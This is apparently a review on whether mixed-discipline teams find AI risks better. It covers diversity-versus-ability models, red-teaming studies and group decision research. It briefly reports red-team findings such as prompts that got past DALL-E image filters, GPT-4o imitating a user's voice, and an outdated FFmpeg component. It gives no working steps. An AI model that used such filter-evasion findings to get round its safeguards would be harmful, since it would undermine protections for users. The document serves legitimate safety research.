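- Everyone scores answers in the same way, one answer is best, and no two answers have the same score.
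- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and a solver who works on the same answer twice gains nothing the second time.
- Every solver, working alone, sometimes stops short of the best answer.
- Whenever an answer falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
- A single solver has the highest average score.
- Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the answer.
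- The pool contains unlimited identical copies of each solver.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets these conditions. The example has four possible answers, and the table below lists the answer each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Starting answer and its score | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
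| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, Solver 1 averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69. Ten copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, because Solver 2 can move from b to c and Solver 1 can move from c to d. Adding a different solver helps only if it can make progress where the others cannot. Solver 3 also differs from Solver 1, but adding it to Solver 1 changes nothing, because it gets stuck at b too.

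In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The original version omitted the condition that no two answers have the same score, and she gave a counterexample. With that condition added, little remains to be proved, because the assumptions already imply that the whole pool always finds the best answer and that copies of the best solver sometimes don't.

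Thompson also objected that the theorem's group of best solvers consists of copies of a single solver. Suppose we choose among six solvers by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once. Ten thousand rolls will almost certainly pick the best solver at least fifty times, so the best fifty picks will all be copies of that solver. Page had used the theorem to advise employers on how to choose two hundred people from thousands of applicants, but employers can't clone applicants, and two excellent engineers don't do identical work.

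The simulation avoids some of these problems. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100, where a higher point represents a better answer. Each solver has a rule of three numbers, such as 3, 7 and 12, and tries jumps of those lengths in turn, moving whenever a jump leads higher. Each solver in a group starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher point. Over 1,000 rings, nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals. The random group won 97.6% of the time, though usually by a small margin.

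Thompson had reproduced this kind of result too, but credited it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, and every one did worse than the median random group. Grim and colleagues replied that the measure was flawed because it treats the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they try the same three jumps. Groups they built to include as many different jumps as possible significantly outperformed random ones. Coverage explains this result as well, since the best individuals on a given ring tend to use the same few jumps, just as three security engineers tend to find the same faults.

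Other replies have repaired the theorem without making it much more informative. Page and others added the missing condition, and one defender argued that the rest of Thompson's critique did little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Romaniega answered that the assumptions still presuppose the conclusion, since they guarantee that somebody can always improve on an imperfect answer. He also offered a version without clones in which ability beats diversity. A developer needs to find out whether anyone on the team can make progress where the engineers get stuck, so a theorem that assumes someone can is of little help.

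The simulation result also depends on the kind of problem. On a random ring, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so Grim and colleagues describe the best performers as lucky rather than expert. They then made the rings smoother by giving neighbouring points similar heights. Rules that worked well on one ring now worked well on others, and beyond a modest degree of smoothness the group of best performers won, again by a small margin. Random groups regained the lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of jumps. Increasing the group size also shifted the advantage from the best performers to random groups.

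By analogy, a developer should prefer the most able specialists for problems where established skills carry over from case to case, such as finding familiar kinds of security flaws in code. A varied group is more useful when nobody knows which method will work. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* similarly reports that, in earlier research, ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems, while diversity mattered more when people had to estimate a quantity. But the analogy relies on abstract models, and another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability.

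In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated solvers who shared what they knew with their neighbours. Placing solvers with different abilities next to one another worked best throughout. In the long run, however, it was better to group solvers who knew the same things than to mix those with different knowledge, because grouping preserved differences across the network as a whole. If people behave similarly, a microbiologist who spends years among engineers may come to look for the same risks they do. A company could reduce that danger by letting its specialists keep working with others in their field.

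### Comparing inspectors' lists

Usability specialists often ask several people to inspect the same interface separately, since one person rarely notices every fault. Engineers looking for hazards in a chemical plant usually bring together people from several disciplines. Researchers can use either practice to test whether mixed backgrounds help, but only if they record who found each problem and compare mixed groups with groups of the same size whose members have similar backgrounds.

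The overlap between two specialists' lists of risks is a useful start, but it is easy to misread. In the invented example with 30 risks, any specialist working alone lists 8 on average. Two security engineers would share about 3.8 risks and find 12.2 different risks in total, while a security engineer and a microbiologist would share only about 1.3 and find 14.7.

An estimate of the total number of risks based on overlap can be too high or too low. The estimate would be about 17 from the two engineers' lists and about 49 from the mixed pair's. Low overlap is a sign that a developer's inspectors are looking in different places, but it can also mean that one of them is listing faults that don't exist, so somebody still has to check each item.

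*Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) measured how much different AI agents add to one another when fixing software. Ten different agents together resolved twice as many issues as the average agent did alone, and more than ten runs of a single agent did. The doubling also implies that the agents' errors were strongly correlated. If the average agent resolved 25% of the issues and the errors were independent, ten agents should together resolve about 94%, but doubling gives only 50%. The combined total also assumes that someone can pick the correct fix from ten candidates.

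Wu and colleagues found a similar overlap while building the test for their medical study. They asked eight AI models to suggest appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case and collected 17,278 suggestions, but only 4,249 remained after they grouped identical and very similar ones. A safety team that pools several long lists will probably spend much of its time removing duplicates.

None of these studies compared human inspectors from different fields with an equally large group from the same field. The medical study did include a randomised trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without help from an AI model. The physicians and the model tended to leave out different things. If the physicians had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the model did. But they left out many appropriate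 recommendations that were on their screens.

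## What studies of AI red teams and risk workshops found

In red-teaming, attackers try to make an AI model misbehave, and annotators then read the conversations and judge whether it did. A person's background could matter for one job and not the other. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested its effect on both jobs at Google DeepMind.

### Attacking and judging

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, trying to make it break one of its content rules. A program assembled each attacker's instructions largely at random, including which rule to target, how aggressively to push and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of these attacks and outsiders made the rest. Most annotators of these conversations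 also belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers collected outsiders' ratings for comparison.

| Result | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attack broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Annotator flagged hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Annotator flagged a stereotype | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if membership made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, members were no better than outsiders at making the chatbot fail, but they flagged more hate speech.

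The size of the difference between annotators is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures for outsiders. For hate speech and stereotypes together, members flagged 45% of conversations, while outsiders flagged 30% according to the text, 39% according to the results table and 38% according to an appendix. The 30% is almost certainly a mistake, because a combined rate should lie between the rates for the two rules, which are both 41% in the results table. The true gap is probably 4 to 6 points rather than 15, and it comes mostly from hate speech.

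The result for attackers also does not clearly show "no difference". Members led by 6 points (p = 0.10), which is compatible with anything from a 1-point advantage for outsiders to a 13-point advantage for members. On the other measure, breaking the targeted rule, outsiders did slightly better.

Members and outsiders also seemed to object to different things. Members more often flagged "positive" stereotypes and indirect references to their group. Outsiders were more likely to flag a chatbot that failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to excuse one that added a disclaimer. When two annotators disagreed strongly, a third read both explanations and gave another rating, usually agreeing partly with each.

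There was no agreed standard for what counts as hate speech, so more flags do not necessarily mean more accurate judgements. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have the most legitimate say on whether it is offensive. That is a good reason to include them, but it would not apply to questions such as whether a chemical recipe works.

The experiment varied demographic membership but not training. Medical professionals annotated the conversations about medicine, and professional fact-checkers annotated those about public discourse. The paper has no comparison ratings from people without that training, so readers can't tell what the specialists added. Deliberately mismatching professions, as the researchers did with demographic groups, would have directly tested disciplinary expertise.

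Judging took 1,622 hours, about as long as the 1,614 spent attacking. A developer that recruits specialists only as attackers may therefore leave the judging, half the work, to people who can't recognise what the specialists found.

### Where red teams look

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 red team and a 2023 public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and with real conversations that users of a proprietary model had flagged for undesired behaviour. An algorithm sorted the conversations into 20 themes. The shares below come from their published counts for seven of those themes, some of them combined.

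| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Racism and gender or race bias | 4% | 6% | 3% | 42% |
| Crime and malicious requests | 2% | 36% | 8% | 4% |

More than half of the conversations users flagged fell into the top three themes, compared with about 2% of the STAR conversations. None of the red-team collections fully matched users' complaints.

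Some of this mismatch is harmless. A user may flag a chatbot for a dull answer or a needless refusal, which a safety team can reasonably ignore. The STAR attackers had instructions to focus on bias and, unlike ordinary users, could not upload documents. But bad advice can also be dangerous, and a red team that seldom asks for advice is unlikely to find it.

Attackers in the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises also clustered around a few themes, even though their instructions were more open-ended. About a quarter of the DEF CON conversations fell into two themes centred on passwords and personal or financial data. Recruiting a varied group may therefore do little to widen the range of risks found if everyone goes after the same easy targets.

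Instructions can change the results even when the attacker stays the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the target was just "physical harm" in the vaguest version, loss of life in the next, and manufacturing the poison ricin in the most specific. They gave all 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

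The vaguest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that included examples of harm also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse. People may not respond to wording as an AI attacker does, but the experiment suggests that differences in instructions could distort comparisons between teams. If a biologist is told to look for a particular toxin and an engineer is told to look for "physical harm", a difference in their results may come from the instructions.

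### How developers have chosen their testers

In 2022 Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models to test what ordinary people could get a model to do. Feffer and colleagues quote the instructions as "make the AI behave badly". Most of the crowdworkers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 in 2023.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company matched testers to each model. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who understood misleading images and biased depictions. The company also considered testers' education, gender, age, location and languages.

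OpenAI's staff usually made the first decisions about which areas to test, since they knew the model and had seen the early results. Outside experts could then refine or widen the list. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it can miss risks in fields the staff overlook. If no one on the staff suspects that a model could cause trouble in veterinary medicine, for example, no one will recruit a vet to look for it.

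Each tester documented their own findings, usually in a set format, and OpenAI staff then combined them. In this respect the exercise was more multidisciplinary than interdisciplinary. OpenAI also decided which findings violated its policies and whether to write a new policy for findings that no existing policy covered. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

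Microsoft kept a permanent red team and called in specialists when it needed them. The team began in 2018, focusing on conventional security and attacks on older kinds of machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. The team asked subject experts to assess answers that neither its staff nor an AI model could judge reliably, particularly in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. It was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

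At Microsoft, then, much of the specialists' contribution was judging answers. This fits the STAR result, where background made a detectable difference to annotators but not to attackers. However, the team has to realise when it cannot judge an answer itself. An engineer may see nothing wrong with an incorrect dose in a fluent reply about medicine, and so have no reason to call a doctor.

Ahmad and colleagues expected the need for expert judges to grow, because people need more knowledge to assess more capable models' answers. AI judges have also improved since then, so the fields in which a developer needs a human specialist may have changed. OpenAI's account dates from November 2024 and Microsoft's from January 2025, so neither reliably shows how the companies choose testers now.

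Smaller developers may have much less choice. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Five were dedicated red teamers inside an organisation, five were academic researchers, two worked for outside contractors, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, one was a product manager, and only one was an external expert, in risk and crisis management. One of the engineers worked on psychological therapy, and the product manager worked on school education. These two may have had colleagues with the relevant training, but specialists in those harms were not the only people looking for them.

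Few of these red teamers used research on the people who would use their systems. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view, but gave vague answers when the interviewers asked whom they were protecting. One company recruited real users, choosing people aggressive enough to make good attackers. At a social media company, four colleagues each monitored a different list of keywords and discussed only those keywords. This arrangement would have given them little chance to combine what they knew, even if they had come from four disciplines.

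Public exercises recruit far more broadly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one that enrolled 457 US residents. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists, policymakers and security professionals as well as AI researchers. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. Two teams drawn from the 30 highest scorers later tested office software at a security conference.

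Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house red teams are often too uniform and rely too much on the developer's own categories of harm. But they report no comparison with a similar group of engineers, and some of the tasks, such as getting a film guide to give away an ending, were unlikely to show a benefit from specialist training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends cross-functional teams without testing them, and assigns the search for weaknesses in the model itself to technical teams.

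### Failures that particular testers found

Developers' accounts include several failures that came to light because of who was testing, or how:

- Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI then built tests to detect any departure from the approved voices.
- Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found "visual synonyms", a class of prompts that got past its filters against sexual images. The company strengthened the filters before release.
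- Microsoft's red team found that an AI video service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the company's internal systems. The service's developers updated the program and isolated it from the network.

Only the FFmpeg flaw clearly required professional knowledge, specifically of conventional security engineering. This is a good reason to include a security engineer on a team of machine-learning researchers, who might test the model thoroughly but never examine the software around it. Ahmad and colleagues do not give the professions of the people who found the other two failures, and noticing one of those failures, the model speaking in the user's voice, takes no special training.

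The scientists who tested OpenAI's o1 models are a better example of people using specialist knowledge, although they produced an assessment rather than finding a single failure. They examined the models' knowledge of laboratory safety and ability to develop protocols for biological experiments. Someone without laboratory experience could easily misjudge whether a protocol would work.

These cases show that a particular tester can catch something important, but not how often this happens or whether another engineer would have caught as much. None of them compares teams, and the accounts do not show that other people had searched the same system for as long and missed the fault. OpenAI's staff might have found the voice problem a week later. Companies are also more likely to publish a striking discovery than to report that an expert searched for two weeks and found nothing.

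### A practitioners' list and a simulated one

Risk workshops are closer than red teaming to risk identification as a whole, because participants list possible harms without having to produce them. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) used the results of eight workshops on AI companion chatbots. Forty-five AI practitioners took part, in groups of four to seven. They started from a blank page, had an hour and 45 minutes, and identified 244 distinct risks.

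Of the 45 workshop participants, 27 worked in or studied computer science, AI or data science. Six came from health and life sciences, three from the humanities and ethics, and three from business. The organisers balanced each workshop between company staff, researchers and students, rather than by discipline. No workshop was made up only of computer scientists, so there is no comparison group for judging whether the other participants helped identify the 244 risks.

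Zhou and colleagues then built a program in which an AI model played many people with an interest in the chatbot. The first roles included developer, user and regulator. Each simulated person suggested others whom the system might affect, and the list grew to include a parent, a clinical pharmacist and a mental health researcher. The program arranged them in a network of close groups with a few links between them. Each simulated person read its neighbours' risks before listing its own. The program could give priority to risks from people who connected otherwise separate groups.

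To see whether the resulting list was useful, the researchers recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams of three or four. They randomly assigned five teams to start from a report of risks the practitioners had listed, and the other six to start from the same number of simulated risks. Each team then mapped three rounds of consequences, starting with the chatbot and asking what would happen next.

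| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list (5 teams) | Simulated list (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second round | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third round | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the simulated list named 35% more risks than the teams with the practitioners' list, and all of the extra risks came in the later rounds. They named more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4) and more failures of the AI system itself (3.5 compared with none). The other teams named slightly more privacy and security risks.

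Zhou and colleagues call the improvement significant but give no test statistic, and one or two unusually talkative teams could shift an average taken over only five or six teams. They also counted and categorised the 11 teams' risks but did not have anyone rate whether they were valid or serious, so a longer list could include more weak ideas.

The experiment varied the starting list, but every team consisted of the same kind of people, so it provides no direct evidence about whom to invite. The wording of the lists may also have mattered. The simulated list had concrete entries, such as a chatbot missing signs that a user is in danger, that make it easy to imagine what happens next. Some of the practitioners' entries were much more abstract, such as "difficulties in legislating effectively".

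### Whether simulated specialists can replace real ones

A simulated pharmacist costs almost nothing and is available at any hour. If it identifies the risks a real pharmacist would, a developer could get much of the benefit of an interdisciplinary team without recruiting one.

Zhou and colleagues' results are encouraging on breadth. Five AI experts rated the novelty of risks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a five-point scale. Risks from a single AI model averaged 2.32, and those from a standard group of simulated people without the network averaged 2.98. The best version of the new program scored 3.48. A network with only five fixed roles and the same way of ranking risks scored 2.36, so assigning a few job titles to a model did little by itself. Thirty fixed roles scored 3.12, though some of that gain may come from having more simulated people.

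These ratings covered only the simulated risks that matched something on the practitioners' list, so they can't show whether the program produced any risks the practitioners had missed. The simulated parent received the top novelty score for suggesting that users might rely too heavily on the chatbot. But the practitioners had also listed social alienation from over-reliance, and that risk was in the report the researchers gave the comparison teams.

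In the other direction, only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched any of the simulated ones. The other 136 roughly indicate how many risks a developer might miss by cancelling the workshops, although some may have been trivial, and the matching process could have missed matches for others.

Simulated specialists that all run on one model are also likely to make many of the same errors. A prompt can make the model approach a question as a pharmacist or a parent would, but it does not give the model knowledge it lacks. The earlier experiments with mixed models suggest that a developer should at least run the specialists on different models.

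Real people also know things that nobody has written down. A pharmacist may have seen patients misread a label last week, and a teenager may know how friends at school talk to a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may turn into caricatures and the program could miss harms rooted in culture or emotion. They recommend using the program to prepare for a workshop with real participants, and say that developers must not give its output to auditors or regulators as evidence of what real people think.

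A simulation can quickly cover the obvious risks and suggest which specialists to invite, and using it this way seems reasonable on the present evidence. Whether it can replace those specialists is unknown, because the study did not compare a simulated pharmacist with a real one. In the medical trial, physicians and an AI model tended to leave out different things, which suggests that a developer would benefit from using both simulations and specialists.

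### What people on mixed teams report

Unlike a count of risks, interviews can show how a colleague's knowledge changed a design. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees included ten data scientists, five designers, four testers and three programmers.

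The clearest example came from a sign language translation project. Participants said a deaf colleague had made the team rethink how people would interact with the system, and one said this had "completely changed the way we worked". Another participant described revising a set of training images to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions. Participants also said varied teams were better at questioning assumptions, such as the idea that men's experience is the default.

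Most of these examples concern personal experience rather than training. The researchers write that they lacked the evidence to separate the effects of different kinds of diversity. In some of the strongest statements, participants imagined what an all-white or otherwise uniform team would probably overlook rather than describing an actual comparison.

The participants reported no conflict or other drawbacks of diversity, although other research on software teams has found communication problems and tension. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that their framing may explain this, because they asked how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, and people in the field regard both diversity and reducing bias as good. The researchers also knew who the participants were, so participants may have given answers they thought would sound acceptable. The company had agreed to let its staff take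 part, and some participants had recommended colleagues for interview.

The accounts are still useful for working out how a benefit could arise. The deaf colleague, for example, seems to have helped by being present while the team was still designing the system. An outside tester with the same knowledge might have found the problem just before release, when it would have been much more expensive to fix. But the interviews can't show how many problems the teams missed, or whether consulting a few users would have revealed the ones they found.

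### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no trial that randomly assigned people to single-discipline or mixed-discipline teams and measured how well the teams identified AI risks. Such a trial may exist. The studies above can't substitute for one because none of them varied the disciplines on a team.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that what a red team finds can depend on its composition, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model. A trial of composition would have to hold the other three constant. It should also separate attacking from judging. Researchers could have single-discipline and mixed teams attack the same model, then give every conversation to both a single-discipline and a mixed panel of annotators. If the mixed panel flagged more answers as dangerous, whichever team had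 elicited them, the developer would know to spend its money on expert judges.

A large developer could afford such a trial. Suppose one kind of team succeeds in 35% of its attacks and the other in 41%, a gap that was not statistically significant in STAR. A trial would need about 1,000 conversations from each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. STAR's attackers completed about five conversations an hour, so the attacks would take roughly 400 hours, and two panels would need perhaps another 800 hours to judge the results. The trial would need more conversations if those by the same person or team tend to succeed or fail together, as seems likely. Specialists would also charge more than STAR's participants, and the researchers would have to find enough of them with similar levels of skill.

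## Why specialists fail to share what they know

A microbiologist cannot improve a release decision if she never mentions what she knows. She may leave it out unintentionally because the discussion never reaches her subject. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" problems, which a group can solve only if members share facts that no one else in the group has.

### A release decision with a hidden profile

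Suppose an engineer, a microbiologist and a lawyer have to decide whether a company should release a model. All three have read a product memo with four reasons to release it. Each has also found two reasons to hold it back that the others do not know.

| | Reasons to release | Reasons to hold |
|---|---|---|
| All three know | Better answers, lower running costs, a fix for an old fault, strong demand | None |
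| Only the engineer knows | None | Filters weaken in long conversations; logs miss some requests |
| Only the microbiologist knows | None | The model corrects a common laboratory mistake; it suggests substitutes for a restricted chemical |
| Only the lawyer knows | None | The model gives wrong deadlines for court appeals; it repeats private details from old cases |

If all ten reasons carry the same weight, each specialist sees four reasons to release the model and two to hold it, and so favours release. Together they have the same four reasons to release it but six to hold it. If they voted before the discussion, they would all choose release, which would be the wrong decision. With two more specialists, each with two more private reasons to hold, the group would have ten reasons to hold and four to release, but all five would still vote for release.

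Sharing a few private reasons is not enough to change the result. If each specialist shares one, everyone knows four reasons to hold and four to release. The specialists have to share at least four of the six private reasons before most of the team knows more reasons to hold than to release.

A hidden profile is a deliberately hard case. If the private reasons had also favoured release, the specialists could have chosen correctly without sharing them. It is unclear how many real release decisions have this structure, but some could. Everyone in a company tends to hear about a new model's scores and the demand for it, while only the person who tested for a hazard may know about it.

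### The student election experiment

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the experiment that started this line of research. Stasser and Titus asked 228 university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

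In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. At least one member had read each good point, so a group could still have worked out that A was best. The researchers warned all the students that other members of their group might have different information. They also collected the descriptions before the discussion, so members had to rely on memory.

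Stasser and Titus split the information in two ways. In one version, every member's information favoured B. In the other, it favoured B for half the group and C for the other half, because the researchers expected disagreement to make people share more.

| | Everyone had all the facts | Split facts favoured B | Split facts favoured B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
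| Members who preferred A afterwards | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Across both versions, only 18% of the 38 groups with split information chose the best candidate, compared with 83% of the 18 fully informed groups. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. Where the split facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help either.

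Members mostly seem to have reminded one another of what they already knew. In the groups with split information, they remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most had read those points at the start. Their memory of the winner's faults, the information they most needed from one another, did not improve significantly.

Members' initial preferences largely determined the group's choice. Across all conditions, the majority's candidate won in 24 of the 25 groups where three members agreed at the start and the fourth did not. All seven groups that chose candidate A even though information was split among their members included at least two people who already preferred A.

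### How large the effect is

Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, as reported in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024).

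Lu and colleagues also compared two measures of how well groups shared information. According to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of unshared information it brought up, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion concentrated on unshared information. For a safety team, this suggests that it matters more for every specialist to share their facts than for the group to avoid talking about familiar ones.

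Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found much the same in groups of three that had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected their decisions.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups, though some of the studies did not use hidden profiles. It adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for imprecise measurement.

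| Relationship | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Sharing of any kind and team performance | 0.42 |
| Sharing facts that only one member had and performance | 0.50 |
| General openness of communication and performance | 0.32 |
| Structured discussion and sharing | 0.41 |
| Similarity of members and sharing | 0.22 |

As in the research on job-related diversity, the link looked stronger when people rated the team's performance (0.51) than when studies used objective measures such as profits or scores in a simulation (0.21).

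Teams with similar members shared more information, as the last figure in the table shows, although they had less to gain from sharing it. Teams also shared more when more of their members could have reached the right answer alone. The similarity figure comes from only nine studies, and some of those measured how similar members felt to each other rather than how similar their training was. Still, a developer can't assume that a mixed team will use its extra knowledge.

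Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also measured the preference for discussing shared facts. It was strong overall (0.69), and stronger for questions of judgement (0.86, from only four studies) than for problems with a demonstrably right answer (0.62). A release decision is usually a question of judgement, since nobody can prove in the meeting that the model is safe enough.

Groups can avoid this failure. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of three to six strangers up to 15 minutes to choose a candidate for a university post, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly. Participants could make notes to use in the discussion, and knew that only one candidate was best and that every attribute counted equally. Any of these conditions might have helped, but the experiment did not test whether they did. The successful groups did not talk for clearly longer than the others, so a longer meeting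 may not be enough.

### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is the same arithmetic as for finding risks. A fact is more likely to come up if several people could mention it. Suppose each specialist in the release example has a 0.4 chance of mentioning any reason they know. A reason that only the lawyer knows comes up with probability 0.4, but one that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784. On average, the team hears 3.1 of the four reasons to release and only 2.4 of the six reasons to hold, so the discussion seems to support release even though nobody has tried to slant it.

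If each specialist mentions a reason with probability 0.4, and they simply count the reasons they know, the chance that most of them end up with more reasons to hold than to release is about 15%. If that probability is 0.8, the chance rises to about 85%. How readily people speak could therefore make a large difference to the decision.

People also tend to mention facts that support what they already think. Stasser and Titus suggest that such facts come to mind more easily, and that group members expect one another to argue for the option they prefer. In the example, all three specialists lean towards release, so each is more likely to mention the strong demand than the two hazards they found.

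Colleagues then reward this behaviour. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which each participant exchanged information with a fictitious partner. Participants thought more highly of partners who confirmed their preferences, and positive feedback led them to discuss more confirming information. Repetition may add to the problem. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, groups repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones, and people find a point harder to discount when they have heard it several times.

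Even complete sharing doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. They still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts by their first preference. A later estimate, cited by Nicholson and colleagues, was less pessimistic but still implied that almost half of groups would fail after a full exchange. A lawyer who already favours release, for example, may hear about the laboratory mistake and decide it is probably minor.

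Paying people to get the answer right does not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic of a candidate a numerical value and paid groups for choosing the best one. The groups still did worse than they would have by guessing. Payment gave everyone the same goal, so conflicting goals are unlikely to explain the result. This suggests that a bonus for safe releases would do little to help a team that forgets or misjudges its own evidence.

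### What helps groups share and use their facts

Genuine disagreement before the discussion can help. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate, and groups that began with some disagreement made better decisions. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit when a group was split between two inferior candidates, so a team cannot count on every disagreement to help.

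Disagreement is harder to use when a manager has to assign it. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, told each member of a group to argue for a different candidate. The groups discussed more facts, but their decisions did not improve. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's favoured option. These groups made better decisions than groups with free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make people less willing to carry out the decision. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is better hidden.

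The order of the discussion seems to matter more. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. In a related experiment, 61% of individuals who didn't hear others' preferences found the answer, compared with 28% of those who did. Hearing others' preferences made people less likely to find the answer even when one of those preferences was correct.

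Telling team members who is expert in what also helps. Nicholson and colleagues list this intervention, tested in a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, among the few that improved both the exchange of information and the decision. It probably works because people more readily accept an unfamiliar claim from someone whose job is to know about it, and because they know whom to ask. Interdisciplinary teams have an advantage here, since colleagues can tell roughly what a microbiologist knows from her job title. They can't tell from it that she has also noticed a gap in the logs, so the chair would do well to ask each person what they have examined.

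Groups also shared information better and made better decisions when they had to rank every option instead of just picking one. Making them answerable to an outside audience improved neither sharing nor decisions. This is a reason to doubt that a regulator's scrutiny would make a team pool its knowledge, although the experimental audience had far less power than a regulator.

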